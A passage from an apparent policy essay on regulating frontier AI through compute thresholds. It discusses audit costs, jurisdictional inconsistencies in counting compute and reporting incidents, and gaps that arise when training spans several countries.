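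Checking the reports would take more work than collecting them. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies could manipulate how they count compute and that regulators would respond by auditing their training practices. The audits would take up technical staff's time without necessarily making any model safer. This is a good reason to audit mainly projects near a threshold, where the exact count can change a developer's duties. If a model was trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, a 20% error in the count would not change whether a threshold of 10²⁶ applies.

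*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Mueller's argument that governing AI compute would require total control over computing infrastructure, because AI compute is "just distributed computing". Mueller calls such control unrealistic at best. This objection is strong against a treaty that has to find every small cluster, but weaker against a rule for large companies, because officials can find their offices, customers and bank accounts without tracking every machine.

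Complicated laws are also harder to pass. CSIS finds that the strictest state bills failed while more modest ones became law. A legislature that insists on every layer may end up passing no law at all. SB 1047 was one of the bills that failed, but its veto doesn't show that its combination of duties would have worked badly.

Differences between jurisdictions could leave gaps even if every law had several layers. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that states with similar compute thresholds might count compute differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another. The Center for Data Innovation expects legal definitions of frontier models to diverge further.

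Incident-reporting rules already differ. CSIS reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. SB 53 usually allows 15 days, and many breaches fall outside it, as the Hugging Face hack showed.

The sample rule could also fail when training crosses national borders. If the three cloud providers in case (b) were in different countries, each would report 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to its own government, and no government would have the total. The governments would need to exchange reports or agree that the developer's home country should collect them, as bank supervisors did after BCCI collapsed.
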